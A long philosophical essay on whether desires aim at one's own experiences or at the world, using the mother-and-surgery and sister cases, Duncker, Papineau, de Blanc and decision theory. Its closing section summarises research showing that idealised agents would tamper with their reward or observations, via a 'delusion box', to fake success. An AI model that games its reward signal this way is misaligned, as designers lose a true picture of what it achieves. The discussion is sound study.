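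Duncker's evidence is introspective, and a hedonist can say that people are mistaken about why they want things. Duncker replies that the hedonist must then explain why people make this mistake about some desires and not others. People readily admit that they want wine for the taste, but they deny that they want a good cause to win for the feeling it gives them. A wish to look unselfish may explain some of what people say about good causes, but it does not explain what they say about revenge. Someone who wants his enemy ruined has no reputation for kindness to protect, and he too will usually say that he wants the ruin and not the pleasure of hearing about it.

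### The most pleasant idea

None of this answers the more modest thought behind Eby's objection, that a present feeling settles every choice. Moritz Schlick held a view of this kind in *Problems of Ethics* (1939). He regarded ethics as a science and wanted to know what actually moves people. He concluded that when people hesitate between several ideas of what to do, they act on the most pleasant one, or the least unpleasant if all are unpleasant.

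Schlick's law concerns how pleasant an idea is, not how pleasant the future will be, though it sounds like hedonism. It generalizes what Moore said about the port. Duncker's atheist shoots the dictator and expects to die. If the thought of his nation being free is more pleasant to him than the thought of a comfortable life abroad, he acts as Schlick would predict, and the more pleasant thought is about his nation. The law therefore supports the claim that feelings cause preferences, but it is compatible with either view of what the preferences are about.

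The law is also hard to test. If our only evidence that the atheist found one idea more pleasant is that he acted on it, then no action could count against the law. We would need independent evidence of how he felt, such as a measurement taken before he chose.

Peter Carruthers develops a similar modern theory in *Human Motives* (2024). He argues that people decide by imagining the alternatives and responding to them with feeling, and that they need not believe any of the alternatives will bring them pleasure later. The feeling becomes part of how they represent an option and makes the option itself attractive or repulsive. Carruthers thinks a form of hedonism built on this account can escape all the earlier criticisms, but he ultimately rejects it.

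Carruthers (2018) argues in *Valence and Value* that whether hedonism follows depends on what pleasure is. He uses "valence" for the pleasant or unpleasant side of a feeling and finds only two accounts of it general enough to cover every case. On the first, valence is an intrinsic quality of experience. When the mother imagines her son's recovery, a good quality of her own experience then draws her towards the surgery, and Carruthers thinks that motivational hedonism results. On the second account, which he favours, pleasure represents its object as good, much as seeing a tomato represents it as red. Her pleasure then presents the recovery as good, and the recovery itself attracts her. He concludes that people have several kinds of motive, including genuine altruism.

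A follower of Moore might not accept the first half of this, arguing that even if pleasure were only a felt quality, it could cause the mother to want the recovery without being what she wants. But he would then have to explain how a feeling that is not about anything, such as a headache, could make someone want one thing rather than another. Carruthers's account explains this better because it treats the pleasure as already being about something.

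Carruthers (2025), in *Pleasure and Desire*, adds that desire has another component, an urge to act. The urge works like an instruction, since it leads to action unless the person holds it back, and its function is to change the world. But he says it influences decisions only indirectly, because resisting it takes effort and is therefore unpleasant. In his view, the valence enters directly into decisions, alongside the person's beliefs and other desires. So the function of urges isn't enough to show that desires are about the world. That depends largely on whether the valence is about the world as well.

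Some philosophers treat pleasure as a command to get more of the pleasant experience itself. If feelings of this kind guided every decision, some form of hedonism would be true. But it is hard to say which experience the command refers to. Suppose a mother enjoys the thought of her son's recovery and goes to the hospital. The pleasant experience she is having is the thinking, and if the command were only to get more of that, she could obey it by staying at home and daydreaming. To explain why she goes to the hospital, these philosophers would have to say that the command refers to an experience she is imagining, not the one she is having.

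### Duncker's strawberries

Duncker tried to find out whether the pleasantness of something a person merely desires is itself a pleasure. On a walk, he asked a friend whether the idea of eating a plateful of strawberries was pleasant, though the friend knew they had none to look forward to. The friend said it was. When Duncker asked whether the idea gave him actual pleasure at that moment, he said yes.

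Duncker asked the friend whether he would rather go on enjoying this image of berries or eat a real plateful. The friend thought the question silly and chose the real ones. Duncker then imagined taking away the better berries until only poor ones were left. The friend still preferred them to the image, however magnificent, as long as they were at all pleasant to eat. Duncker inferred that no merely anticipated pleasure, however great, could equal a real one, however small. He likened the two to magnitudes in different dimensions and held that only the pleasure of eating was an actual feeling.

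Duncker's second argument is about an explorer dying of thirst in the desert. The explorer's image of drinking is intensely attractive, and it torments him. If the attraction were itself a pleasure, he ought to feel somewhat better for it. Duncker admits a critic could reply that the image does give the explorer pleasure but his thirst outweighs it, so Duncker relies mainly on the strawberry example.

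Duncker also denies that the pleasantness is simply knowledge. A person who is full, or even disgusted, can remember what strawberries taste like and know that hungry people enjoy them. When he starts to want some, the imagined taste becomes attractive without further effort. Duncker compares this to the way a reader shares the feelings of a character in a story without being in the character's situation. He says his nearest predecessor was the Austrian philosopher Alexius Meinong, who wrote in 1910 about *Phantasiegefühle*, or "fantasy feelings". According to Meinong, a person who desires something supposes that it is so and reacts to the supposition with a fantasy feeling, as he might to a work of art. He is drawn to the thing mainly by that feeling.

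The strawberry test relies on one friend's answers to leading questions about hypothetical berries. The friend may have been wrong about what he would choose, and Duncker never specified how long the friend could enjoy the image or how sour the last berry was. Someone with a vivid imagination might prefer a ten-minute daydream to one bad strawberry. Even if the friend always preferred the berries, he might still get a very small pleasure from imagining them.

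A larger problem is that Duncker treats the friend's choice as a measure of his pleasure. The friend wanted strawberries, so he could have got a good deal of real pleasure from the image and still turned it down because it was not a strawberry. The test shows that the image was not an actual pleasure only if people always choose the option that gives them more pleasure, and Duncker does not believe that they do.

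This gap is more awkward for a hedonist than for Duncker. If the hedonist insists that people always choose the greater pleasure, he has to accept that the image gave the friend less pleasure than even the poorest berry. If he says the image gave more, then the friend gave up pleasure to get berries. He can reply that images never please anyone very much, but that makes it harder to claim that people choose an outcome for the pleasure of thinking about it.

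Duncker's conclusion applies only to what he calls pure desire, in which the person does not expect to get what they want. He agrees that looking forward to something can be a real pleasure. A child who hears that she will soon have some candy jumps around and claps her hands, and she looks quite different when she is eating it. People can also have a foretaste of a coming pleasure, which Duncker thinks is easier with sex than with food. The mother who expects the surgery to work may feel real pleasure when she pictures her son in the garden, while a mother with no hope has only what Meinong would call a fantasy feeling, along with a good deal of sorrow.

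Moore called the pleasure that causes a desire an actual pleasure, so he and Duncker disagree about what the friend felt on his walk. Laboratory studies of how people react to imagined outcomes are a better way to settle this than Duncker's conversation with his friend. But whichever of them is right, the friend wanted to eat strawberries, not to have that feeling, and he said so when Duncker offered him the alternative.

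### Four places for a feeling

A feeling can be a cause of the mother's preference or what the preference is about, and she can have the feeling now or later. The table below shows these four combinations, and all four may be present at once. A later feeling cannot cause an earlier choice, so where the table lists one as a cause, the actual cause is her expectation of that feeling. Defending the experience-only view requires showing that every final preference is about a feeling (the right-hand column). Eby and Schlick offer reasons to think that a present feeling is always among the causes (the top left-hand cell).

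| | The feeling helps to cause her preference | Her preference is about the feeling |
|---|---|---|
| She feels it now | Picturing her son in good health cheers her, and this draws her towards the surgery | She wants the dread she is feeling to stop |
| She expects to feel it later | Thinking of how badly she would grieve brings home to her how much he matters, and she becomes more determined to save him | She wants to feel relieved next month |

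## Whether a preference can reach beyond the agent's own beliefs

Eby had another objection to the sister case, and it would apply even to someone who felt nothing. When the man chooses, he has only his thoughts about what might happen to his sister, so Eby concluded that his preference can only be about those thoughts. The people in the discussion called a person's picture of the world the "map" and the world itself the "territory". Eby held that people mistake a part of the map labelled "territory" for the real thing. His argument comes to this:

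1. People evaluate only their own representations of the world.
2. Anything that works only on representations is only about representations.
3. So no preference is about the world.

In one sense, premise 1 is true. A commenter imagined that all pigs acquired human-like thoughts and emotions overnight, and admitted that this would not change their own view of pig farming until they heard the news. But although people need the news to judge the farms, their judgment is about the farms themselves. On hearing the news, most people would presumably think that the farms had been worse since the night the pigs changed, not since they read about it.

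Eby also denied that people can imagine being successfully deceived. He said that someone who tries to imagine trusting an unfaithful spouse actually imagines herself noticing the deception. A commenter replied that she could imagine not knowing about it. Similarly, the audience of a play can know that a friend is disloyal while understanding that the character who trusts him does not.

### The same argument applied to knowledge

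Somebody asked Eby whether human knowledge is also only about the map and, if not, what the difference is. Beliefs are in the head as much as preferences are. Suppose the mother believes that her son is in Ward 6. According to premise 2, her belief is only about her idea of her son and her idea of the ward. But then it is hard to see how she could be wrong, because her idea of him is in her idea of Ward 6 wherever he actually is. Premise 1 is itself a belief about how people's minds work, so by Eby's reasoning it would be only about his own picture of those minds.

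The argument doesn't help the experience-only view either. For now, the mother can only represent the relief she hopes to feel next month, just as she can only represent her son's recovery. If she can't have preferences about anything she has to represent, she can't have preferences about her own future feelings. Another commenter added that even someone who cared only about his own beliefs would care about part of the world, since his brain is in it.

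Eby answered that knowledge differs from preference because a machine could hold knowledge without any human involvement, whereas "preference" is a label people attach to behaviour. When an animal heads for water, we say it prefers to drink, but according to Eby there is only the behaviour.

This answer supports a different conclusion. If there are no preferences at all, there are none about pleasure either. The contrast with knowledge is also doubtful, because a machine can store a goal as easily as a fact. A ship's autopilot stores two numbers, the ship's present heading and the heading it should steer. If the first can be about the ship's direction when nobody is watching, it is not obvious why the second can't.

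### Thermostats, rocks and plans

Eby compared people to thermostats. A thermostat only brings its sensor reading into line with its setting, even if we say that it wants the room to be warm. If anyone wants a warm room, it is the thermostat's maker. The nearest thing people have to a maker is natural selection, which doesn't want anything. So Eby thought that "aboutness" had to come from an observer. A round rock that looks like the moon isn't about the moon unless somebody connects the two.

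He is right about the rock, but observers can't fully explain aboutness. When a hiker takes the rock for a model of the moon, her thought is about the rock and the moon. If her thought also needed an observer to be about them, a second hiker would have to interpret the first, a third would have to interpret the second, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* uses the term "original intentionality" for aboutness that does not derive from other aboutness. It is hard to see how anyone could project aboutness onto anything unless some thoughts have original intentionality.

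Another participant suggested a connection that the rock lacks. A person's model of the world includes her own possible actions, so she can use it to find one that leads to an outcome she ranks highly. When she carries out her plan, the world comes to match the outcome she represented. Similarly, an architect's drawing matches the finished house because the builders followed it, whereas a damp patch on a wall with the same shape would match only by coincidence.

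Eby accepted that people use models this way but denied that doing so makes the models about the world. When another participant spoke of agents "determining the world", he objected that an agent determines only what it models as the world. This is hard to believe about the surgery, because if it works, it repairs the boy and not just his mother's idea of him.

But carrying out a plan has many results. The surgery also leaves a scar and occupies a hospital bed for a week. We still need to explain why the mother's desire is about her son's health and not about the scar.

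### What fixes the target of a desire

One approach explains what a thought is about by what causes it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, such theories start from the idea that thoughts of dogs are about dogs because dogs cause them. The simplest version cannot account for mistakes. If someone takes crumpled paper blowing down the street for a cat, the paper has caused her "cat" thought. On this version, the thought would be about paper as well as cats, so she would not be wrong.

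The philosopher David Papineau (1993) points out in *The Teleological Theory of Representation* that a desire can't be for everything it brings about, because then people would want its unintended consequences too. He proposes that a desire is for the effect that is its biological purpose. By "purpose" he means only that past selection favoured the desire, or the ability to form it, because it had that effect. People today want food because wanting food led their ancestors to eat. Learning can also select desires, as when a pigeon learns to press a bar for food.

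This answers Eby's point about natural selection, because selection can give a heart the function of pumping blood even though selection doesn't want anything. It also allows for failure, since a heart that stops still has the function of pumping blood, and a hungry person who finds no food still wanted food.

Other theories explain desire through action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the view that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. This tells us what a desire is about only if we already know what the beliefs are about. Some philosophers define a belief's truth condition as whatever condition guarantees that acting on the belief will satisfy the person's desires. Papineau accepts this account of belief but says that combining it with the action-based account of desire, and adding nothing else, is like solving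 one equation with two unknowns. The mother may drive to the hospital because she wants to see her son and believes that he is there, or because she wants coffee and believes that the hospital sells it.

Some philosophers try to break the circle by saying that a desire is for whatever makes it go away. Papineau objects that eating salted peanuts can make people want more of them, and that people who can't get something sometimes stop wanting it. The theory also wrongly implies that the hospital's lie would give the mother what she wanted, because the lie would end her wish for a cure just as a cure would.

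Another proposal is that the object of a desire is whatever result makes someone more likely to repeat what she did. But Papineau has often bought chocolate at the corner shop without coming to want the visit for its own sake. He concludes that people can get what they want without this kind of reinforcement, so reinforcement can't define getting what they want.

Explaining preferences by biological purpose has its own difficulties. Eby asked whether an alarm that formed by accident could have preferences about reality. On Papineau's theory it could not, because no selection process produced it. The theory also implies that an exact copy of the mother, formed by chance this morning and now hurrying to the hospital, doesn't want anything, which is hard to believe.

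The theory may also pick the wrong target. The philosopher Paul Pietroski imagined the kimu, colour-blind creatures in which a mutation produces a brain state that responds to red. They enjoy this state, so they climb a hill each morning to see the sunrise or red flowers. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads because it keeps the kimu away from them. Ruth Millikan, whose theory resembles Papineau's, accepts that the brain state represents a place with fewer snorf, not red. Pietroski thinks that the kimu just like seeing red. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he predicts that if a red flag were planted among the snorf, the kimu would eagerly join them.

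If Pietroski is right, selection favoured a desire because of its effect on the world, even though the desire was for a sight. A hedonist could similarly say that parents want only to stop worrying, and that evolution preserved this desire because it kept children alive. Theories of content can therefore explain how a preference might be about the world, but we need other evidence to tell whether a particular preference is about the world.

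### Things that have not happened yet

The son's recovery next summer cannot have caused anything in his mother's head today. This looks like a serious problem for causal theories, since people mostly want things that haven't happened. Papineau's theory can account for familiar desires, such as wanting lunch, because earlier desires of the same kind led to meals.

A farmer's desire for rain tomorrow is harder to explain by selection. Wanting rain has never made it rain, so selection can't have favoured the desire for having that effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a desire to dance around a magnolia tree under bright stars while wearing two carrots for horns. Probably nobody has ever had this desire, so it has no history of selection.

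The usual answer is that people build such desires out of ideas they already have. The farmer has been rained on and knows what a day is, so he can combine the two ideas, much as he can understand a sentence he has never heard before. Past causes or past selection explain what each idea is about, and the way he combines them explains what the whole desire is about. Similarly, the mother can combine her ideas of her son, good health and next summer. Papineau can accept this answer, but he then has to explain why some desires get their content from their parts while others, such as the desire for food, get theirs as wholes.

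Philosophers disagree about whether someone can want something for a particular person who doesn't exist yet. Suppose the mother wants her first future grandchild to be healthy. That child has not caused any of her thoughts. Adams (1986), in *Time and Thisness*, is inclined to believe that nothing can yet be true or false of a particular future individual, and that we can describe such people only in general terms. If so, she can want only that whoever turns out to be her first grandchild is healthy. *Extending Direct Reference* (1997) defends the view that we sometimes refer to wholly future individuals, and argues that neither causes nor descriptions can explain how. On either view, a false report of a healthy grandchild would not give her what she wants.

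### What the agent does about error

How an agent deals with error can also help us identify the target of its preference. Suppose somebody sets a thermostat to 22.5 degrees and tapes a hand warmer over the sensor. The boiler stays off while the room gets colder. The thermostat can't treat the reading as a mistake, because it contains nothing to check the reading against. It doesn't take a second measurement or keep the hand warmer away. Eby's description fits this thermostat, since we can predict everything it does by saying that it matches its sensor to its setting.

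Suppose that before the surgery a doctor offers the mother a comforting lie like the one in the sister case. If her son dies, she will get cheerful letters in his name and will not remember the offer. If she only wanted to believe he was well, she should accept.

If she wants him to be well, we would expect her to accept that she could be wrong about how he is. She may think he is improving because he sounded happy on the phone, but if a nurse tells her that he has a fever, she changes her mind and asks what can be done. She will also go to some trouble to find out more, perhaps driving three hours for a second opinion that may well be bleaker than the first. And she will resist being deceived, perhaps by refusing the doctor's offer, or by asking a friend to check on the boy in case the staff lie to her anyway.

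The commenter who gave the spouse example linked this to choices under uncertainty. The commenter ranked "my spouse cheats and I find out" above "my spouse cheats and I never know". Suppose the chance of cheating is 50 per cent and the commenter would otherwise go on trusting the spouse. Checking changes little if the spouse is faithful, and leads to the outcome the commenter prefers if the spouse is cheating. So the commenter should check, whereas someone with the opposite ranking should not.

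None of this behaviour is conclusive by itself. A person who cares only about her own comfort will also check the fuel gauge, because being stranded is unpleasant. Some people pay for information out of curiosity. The mother might love her son and still leave a letter unopened if nothing in it could help him. The best evidence is that she checks, and acts on what she learns, even when not knowing would be more comfortable.

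Eby could say that the mother is only comparing one part of her map with another. When someone objected that people who cared only about their maps would want to sabotage their own mapmaking, he replied that they care about the part of the map labelled "territory". But if the mother keeps correcting that part against the evidence, even though this leaves her somewhat worse off, and then uses it to get her son treated, it is hard to say what else she would have to do to count as caring about the territory. Eby agreed that the brain directs its preferences towards what it believes is the outside world.

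A heating system with several sensors would be harder to classify than the thermostat. The philosopher Fred Dretske discussed a similar problem about bacteria that use tiny magnets to swim down to mud with little oxygen. We could say that the magnets indicate a lack of oxygen, or only magnetic north. Adding a light sensor wouldn't settle the matter, since we could say that the bacteria track "north or dim light". Dretske proposed that a creature represents the distant thing only if it can keep learning new ways to detect it, because then no fixed list of signals could be what it represents instead. Barry Loewer objected that learning stops at death, so the list is eventually complete. This may be a problem for Dretske's definition, but the phone calls, blood tests and nurses' faces on the mother's list would have nothing in common except that they are signs of how the boy is doing.

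Tomasik suggests that preferences about one's own brain and preferences about the world may not differ fundamentally. He thinks the difference lies mainly in how abstractly we interpret a nervous system. In his example, we could describe someone who writes "Private" on her diary as wanting her brain to be in a certain state or, more abstractly, as wanting nobody to read the diary.

He is probably right that there is no sharp boundary, as the heating system with several sensors suggests. But his two descriptions of the diarist lead to different predictions about what she will do, and what she does doesn't depend on how abstractly we describe her. Suppose she can buy either a lock or a pill that convinces her the diary is safe. If she wants the diary to stay unread, we would expect her to buy the lock. If she only wants a calm brain, the pill is at least as good.

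### Preferences framed in mistaken concepts

Eby said that when he prefers the wings of a plane not to fall off, he is speaking about the map, because wings do not exist in the territory. Presumably he meant that people, not nature, divide the world into wings and other objects. But a passenger can want the wings to stay on without having a correct theory of matter. If they come off, she doesn't get what she wanted, however a physicist would describe the event. Another commenter compared this to a reference in a computer program, which can keep pointing to the same object even though the program has no information about what is inside it.

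A mistaken belief matters more when the preference depends on it. If a farmer wants to free his sick cow from a witch's curse and then stops believing in curses, it is no longer clear what would satisfy him.

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this kind of situation an ontological crisis. An agent's ontology is its model of what exists. If the agent adopts a better model that lacks the things its goal refers to, it can't tell which outcomes to prefer until it translates the goal into the new model. De Blanc's example is an agent that keeps a region at a certain temperature and understands temperature as the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its new model may not include them.

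Designers can avoid the crisis by defining the agent's goal entirely by what it perceives, because the set of possible perceptions stays the same when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent want it to change its surroundings. A reward signal is only a stand-in for those changes, and the agent may try to manipulate the signal. He adds that humans and other animals rely only partly on this sort of reward learning.

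De Blanc proposes translating the goal instead. For each state in the new model, the agent works out how likely it is to correspond to each state in the old one. It then values the new state at the average of the old values, weighted by those probabilities. To find the probabilities, de Blanc's program searches for a two-way translation that lets each model reproduce, as accurately as possible, the other's predictions about what will happen after each action and what the agent will observe.

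He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere in between. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places. He ran the program ten times from random starting values, and the table shows the best result. The last column shows the result of applying the same translation to a different goal, standing in the second place from the left.

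| Place in the new corridor | Matching place in the old corridor | Value if the goal was the right-hand end | Value if the goal was the second place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | About 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The result for de Blanc's own goal agrees with common sense, but this was an easy test because the agent can see when it is at the right-hand end. The second place is a harder test because the places between the ends all look the same. The translation still gives a sensible answer, but it rates the new middle place half as good as the goal, and it isn't obvious that the agent should care about the middle at all. De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models.

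People face these crises too, and de Blanc thinks we should find out how they resolve them. If the farmer wanted to lift the curse only so that his cow would recover, he can call a vet. He was wrong about why the cow was ill, but he always wanted her to be well. If he also wanted to defeat the witch for its own sake, and no longer believes his neighbour is a witch, there may be nothing in his new picture of the world that would satisfy that desire.

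## Outcomes and utility in decision theory

Decision theory studies how beliefs and preferences should combine when people choose. Its usual rule is that, under uncertainty, a person should prefer the option with the greatest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes the theory as a minimal account of rationality that sets aside which desires are appropriate. The rule therefore doesn't assume hedonism, and "utility" need not mean pleasure. The mother with the sick son can follow the rule whether she wants him to be well or only wants to feel reassured.

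### What people can rank

Since Leonard Savage's work in the 1950s, theorists have usually set out a decision as a table. The philosopher Johanna Thoma gives the example of someone deciding whether to live on a boat. The rows are the person's options, and the columns are states of the world that the person cannot control, such as whether the boat is seaworthy. Each cell describes an outcome the person cares about, such as life on a boat with storm damage.

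Savage called outcomes "consequences" and said they might also be called states of the person, as opposed to states of the world. He let a consequence include anything the person could be concerned about, and listed money, health, the well-being of others and the will of God. Consequences are therefore not limited to the person's experiences, although "states of the person" sounds like the experience-only view. For example, "my sister is well on Mars" can be part of a consequence, even though it is mostly about her.

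Savage also gave an example that helps show how much detail a consequence needs. Before a picnic, a person can afford a bathing suit or a tennis racket, but not both. Swimming with friends is a consequence, and so is sitting on a beach with a useless racket. Owning the suit is not detailed enough to be one, because whether it is better than owning the racket depends on whether the picnic will be near water. The chooser keeps adding detail until no further fact about the world would change her ranking. A hedonist needs to describe only how she will feel. If it would matter to the mother that the boy had died, her description must include whether he is alive as well as whether she feels reassured.

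One part of Savage's theory is awkward for preferences about the world. To rank two consequences, he compares two imaginary acts, each of which produces one of the consequences in every possible state. We can imagine an act that reassures the mother whether or not her son's illness is curable, but it is harder to imagine one that makes him well even if the illness is incurable. A theorist might therefore find it convenient to describe consequences as experiences, but that convenience isn't evidence about what the mother wants.

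Richard Jeffrey avoided the difficulty by treating acts, states and outcomes all as propositions, things that can be true or false. On his theory, the desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the different ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each would be if it were true. "He recovers and I never hear of it" and "I feel relieved" are both propositions, so each can have a desirability.

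John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked with lotteries, which give each possible prize with a known probability. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. She is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If we give Amsterdam 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok gets 3/4. If we give Amsterdam 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok gets 4, which represents the same preferences. Bangkok's number shows where it falls between the other two, not how much she would enjoy it. Two people could have the same numbers even if one dreamed of Cardiff and the other thought it the least bad of three poor options.

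Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that we can describe a person as maximising expected utility if her preferences over lotteries meet certain conditions. One is completeness, meaning that she can compare any two options. Another is transitivity, meaning that if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, she likes C at least as much as A. According to *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives*, the theorems of Frank Ramsey, von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage and Jeffrey make different assumptions, but all show that numbers can represent preferences if their structure is rich and coherent enough. Because these conditions concern how preferences fit together, someone who ranks outcomes only by how many elephants are alive can satisfy them as well as someone who ranks outcomes only by her own comfort.

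Even if people maximise their own utility, that doesn't make them selfish. If the man prefers his sister's survival to the chatbot's company, her survival has the higher utility for him, because we assigned utilities to match his preferences. It doesn't follow that he saves her in order to get utility.

Defining preferences by choices alone would not settle the matter either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this proposal in economics to Paul Samuelson, who wanted in 1938 to stop referring to mental states. The man chose option A over option B, but the options differ both in what happens to his sister and in what he will feel, so his choice alone doesn't show which difference mattered to him. To find out, we would need further choices in which only one of the two varies.

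### Feelings as part of the outcome

Outcomes can include anything a person cares about, including feelings. In 2001 the economists Andrew Caplin and John Leahy extended expected utility theory to cover the feelings people have before they learn how things will turn out. Suppose a patient has to wait a month for a test result. Caplin and Leahy's approach counts her dread during that month as well as the result and the treatment that follows, whereas a simpler model might leave out the dread. On their approach, she might reasonably refuse a test that has a small medical benefit.

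They also showed that such feelings can make people's plans inconsistent over time. The patient may plan a cautious treatment partly to spare herself a month of worry. Once the month is over, she no longer has that reason for caution and may prefer a riskier treatment.

A model like this can include feelings without assuming that nothing else matters. The patient could be a mother who assigns 100 points to her son's recovery and another 5 to a calm month.

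But a theorist who can add anything to an outcome may end up explaining every choice. The philosopher John Broome considered this problem in connection with transitivity. Suppose someone prefers car B to car A because it is faster, C to B because it is safer, and A to C because it is more beautiful. Her preferences are circular, so a dealer could charge her a little for each exchange until she had her original car back and less money. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Broome would say that if the comparison changes how she sees a car, the description of the option should include that. "Car C, chosen over B" and "car C, chosen over A" could then be different outcomes, and her preferences would no longer be circular.

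If every change of context made a new outcome, no preferences could violate transitivity, and the rule would be empty. To avoid this, Broome counts two outcomes as different only if it could be rational to prefer one to the other. This gives the rule content again, but theorists must then judge which preferences are rational instead of relying on structure alone.

A hedonist runs a similar risk if she answers every version of the sister case by attributing another feeling to the man, with no evidence for it besides his choice. So does someone who explains every pleasure-seeking choice by a hidden concern for the world.

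### Knowing what it will be like

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* that some of life's biggest choices depend on something the chooser cannot know in advance. Friedman (2015) sets out Paul's argument and replies to it in *Epistemically Transformative Experience*. Some experiences, such as having a first child or seeing a new colour, teach a person something she could not have learned without having them. According to Paul, rational preferences between outcomes must be based on information about them, which people normally get by imagining what each outcome would be like. They can't do this properly for a wholly new kind of experience. They can rely on other people's testimony, but Paul thinks this would alienate them from their own decision. She concludes that nobody can make such a choice both rationally and authentically.

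Friedman replies that decision theory does not have this consequence. It is a theory of how to act on the beliefs and preferences one has, and it doesn't require people to form their preferences by imagination. People also know a good deal about experiences they have not had. A swimmer can rationally prefer not to be mauled by a shark, although she has never been mauled and might conceivably find it ecstatic. Friedman also doubts that a woman who badly wants a child and acts on that wish is alienated from her decision.

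Friedman adds that exactly how parenthood feels is only one consideration in deciding whether to have a child. A prospective parent may also ask whether she wants to give someone life, whether there should be more people, whether she would become a better person and whether she can afford a child. On the experience-only view, these questions could matter to her only through their effects on her own experience, so without knowing how parenthood feels, she would lack much of what she needs to decide. But if she wants a child to exist and do well for the child's sake, she can value that without knowing exactly how parenthood will feel.

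Friedman's list does not prove that people have such preferences. A hedonist can say that parents worry about money because debt is unpleasant. Preferences about whether there should be more people are harder to explain this way. Even someone with strong preferences about the world may need to know what an outcome will be like. The man can prefer that his sister live even if he doesn't know exactly what decades of silence would be like, but he might choose differently if the silence would be unbearable.

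### Three utility functions for the sister case

We can write the man's possible preferences as three utility functions. In each, he uses his present model to predict what would happen. P(x given option) is the probability he now assigns to x if he chooses that option, and V is the value he gives to each possibility.

- Predicted experiences: utility = the sum of P(e given option) × V(e), where e is a possible course of his later experience.
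- Predicted later beliefs: utility = the sum of P(b given option) × V(b), where b is what he may finally believe about his sister.
- Predicted world-states: utility = the sum of P(w given option) × V(w), where w is what may actually happen to her.

The following numbers are all invented. Suppose he forgets having chosen. Under A, his sister is well but he has no news of her, so he worries (experience worth 30) and is 60 per cent confident that she is well. Under B, she is dead, and there is a 90 per cent chance that the chatbot fools him for life (experience worth 75) and a 10 per cent chance that he eventually finds out and grieves (experience worth 25). A later belief is worth 100 multiplied by his confidence that she is well. Her actually being well is worth 100, and her death is worth 0.

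For option B, the experience score is 0.9 × 75 + 0.1 × 25 = 70. The belief score is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90. The world score is 0, because she is dead whether or not he finds out. The table also shows what would happen if he remembered his choice, and includes an option in which a drug keeps him happy.

| What happens | Predicted experiences | Predicted later beliefs | Predicted world-states |
|---|---|---|---|
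| He chooses A and remembers | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| He chooses B and remembers | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| She dies, he remembers, and a drug keeps him content | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| He chooses A and forgets | 30 | 60 | 100 |
| He chooses B and forgets | 70 | 90 | 0 |

If he will remember, he should choose A over B under all three utility functions, so we can't tell from his choice which one he has. The drug separates experiences from beliefs because it makes him content without convincing him that his sister is alive. He should therefore take it only if his utility function scores experiences.

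Once his memory is erased, his later beliefs about her can differ from what happens to her. He should now choose B if his utility function scores those beliefs, and A if it scores what happens to her. He can raise his score by arranging to be wrong only if the function scores his beliefs.

The effect of the risk of discovery also depends on what he scores. If he scores later beliefs, he should switch to A once the chance of finding out exceeds 40 per cent, because his expected confidence under B then falls below 60 per cent. If he scores experiences, he should switch only once that chance exceeds 90 per cent. If he scores world-states, he should choose A even if the chatbot is certain to fool him.

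He could also have a mixed preference, giving his sister's fate a weight of k and his own experience a weight of 1 − k. If he will forget, A scores 100k + 30(1 − k) and B scores 70(1 − k), so he should choose A if k is more than 2/7 (about 0.29). With these numbers, choosing A shows that he gives some weight to her fate, but he may still give more to his own experience.

All these functions satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, because each gives every outcome a number and ranks options by the average. So the conditions don't determine which function, if any, describes the man's preferences.

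### The delusion box

Computer scientists face a version of this choice when they decide what an artificial agent should maximise. If they reward a robot for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, it may learn to go round in circles. An agent with more control over its surroundings might tamper with the reward itself, as de Blanc warned. Ring and Orseau studied this possibility in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), using idealised agents that learn about their environment and choose the actions with the highest expected utility.

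Each agent's observations of its environment first pass through what Ring and Orseau call a delusion box. The agent can program the box to replace any observation with another. A reinforcement-learning agent's utility is the reward, between 0 and 1, that it receives as part of each observation. It can therefore program the box to make the reward 1 at every step.

Whether it does so depends on how sure it is that the box exists. Let P be its estimate of that probability, and r the average reward it expects if the box exists but it does not use it. Trying to use the box is worth at least P, even if the attempt earns nothing when there is no box. Not using it is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), even if honest work earns the full reward when there is no box. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, reports the same bounds. The agent will use the box once

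P > P × r + (1 − P), which simplifies to P > 1/(2 − r).

If r is 0.7, the threshold is 1/1.3, or about 0.77. The agent may start earlier, because the calculation makes the assumptions least favourable to the box. If it expected 0.7 from honest work whether or not the box existed, it would start once P exceeded 0.7. Making honest work more rewarding raises the threshold, to about 0.95 when r is 0.95, but the threshold stays below 1 as long as r does. The agent can explore until it is as sure as it likes that the box exists, so it will eventually use the box.

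Giving an agent a goal instead of a reward doesn't stop it from faking success if it judges success only by its observations. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent halves the value of success for every extra step it takes. Suppose it could achieve the goal in ten steps, or use a box that alters its observations to fake success in three. If it assigns probability P to the box working, faking is worth at least P/8 and actually achieving the goal is worth at most 1/1,024. The agent will therefore use the box once P exceeds 1/128, which is less than one per cent.

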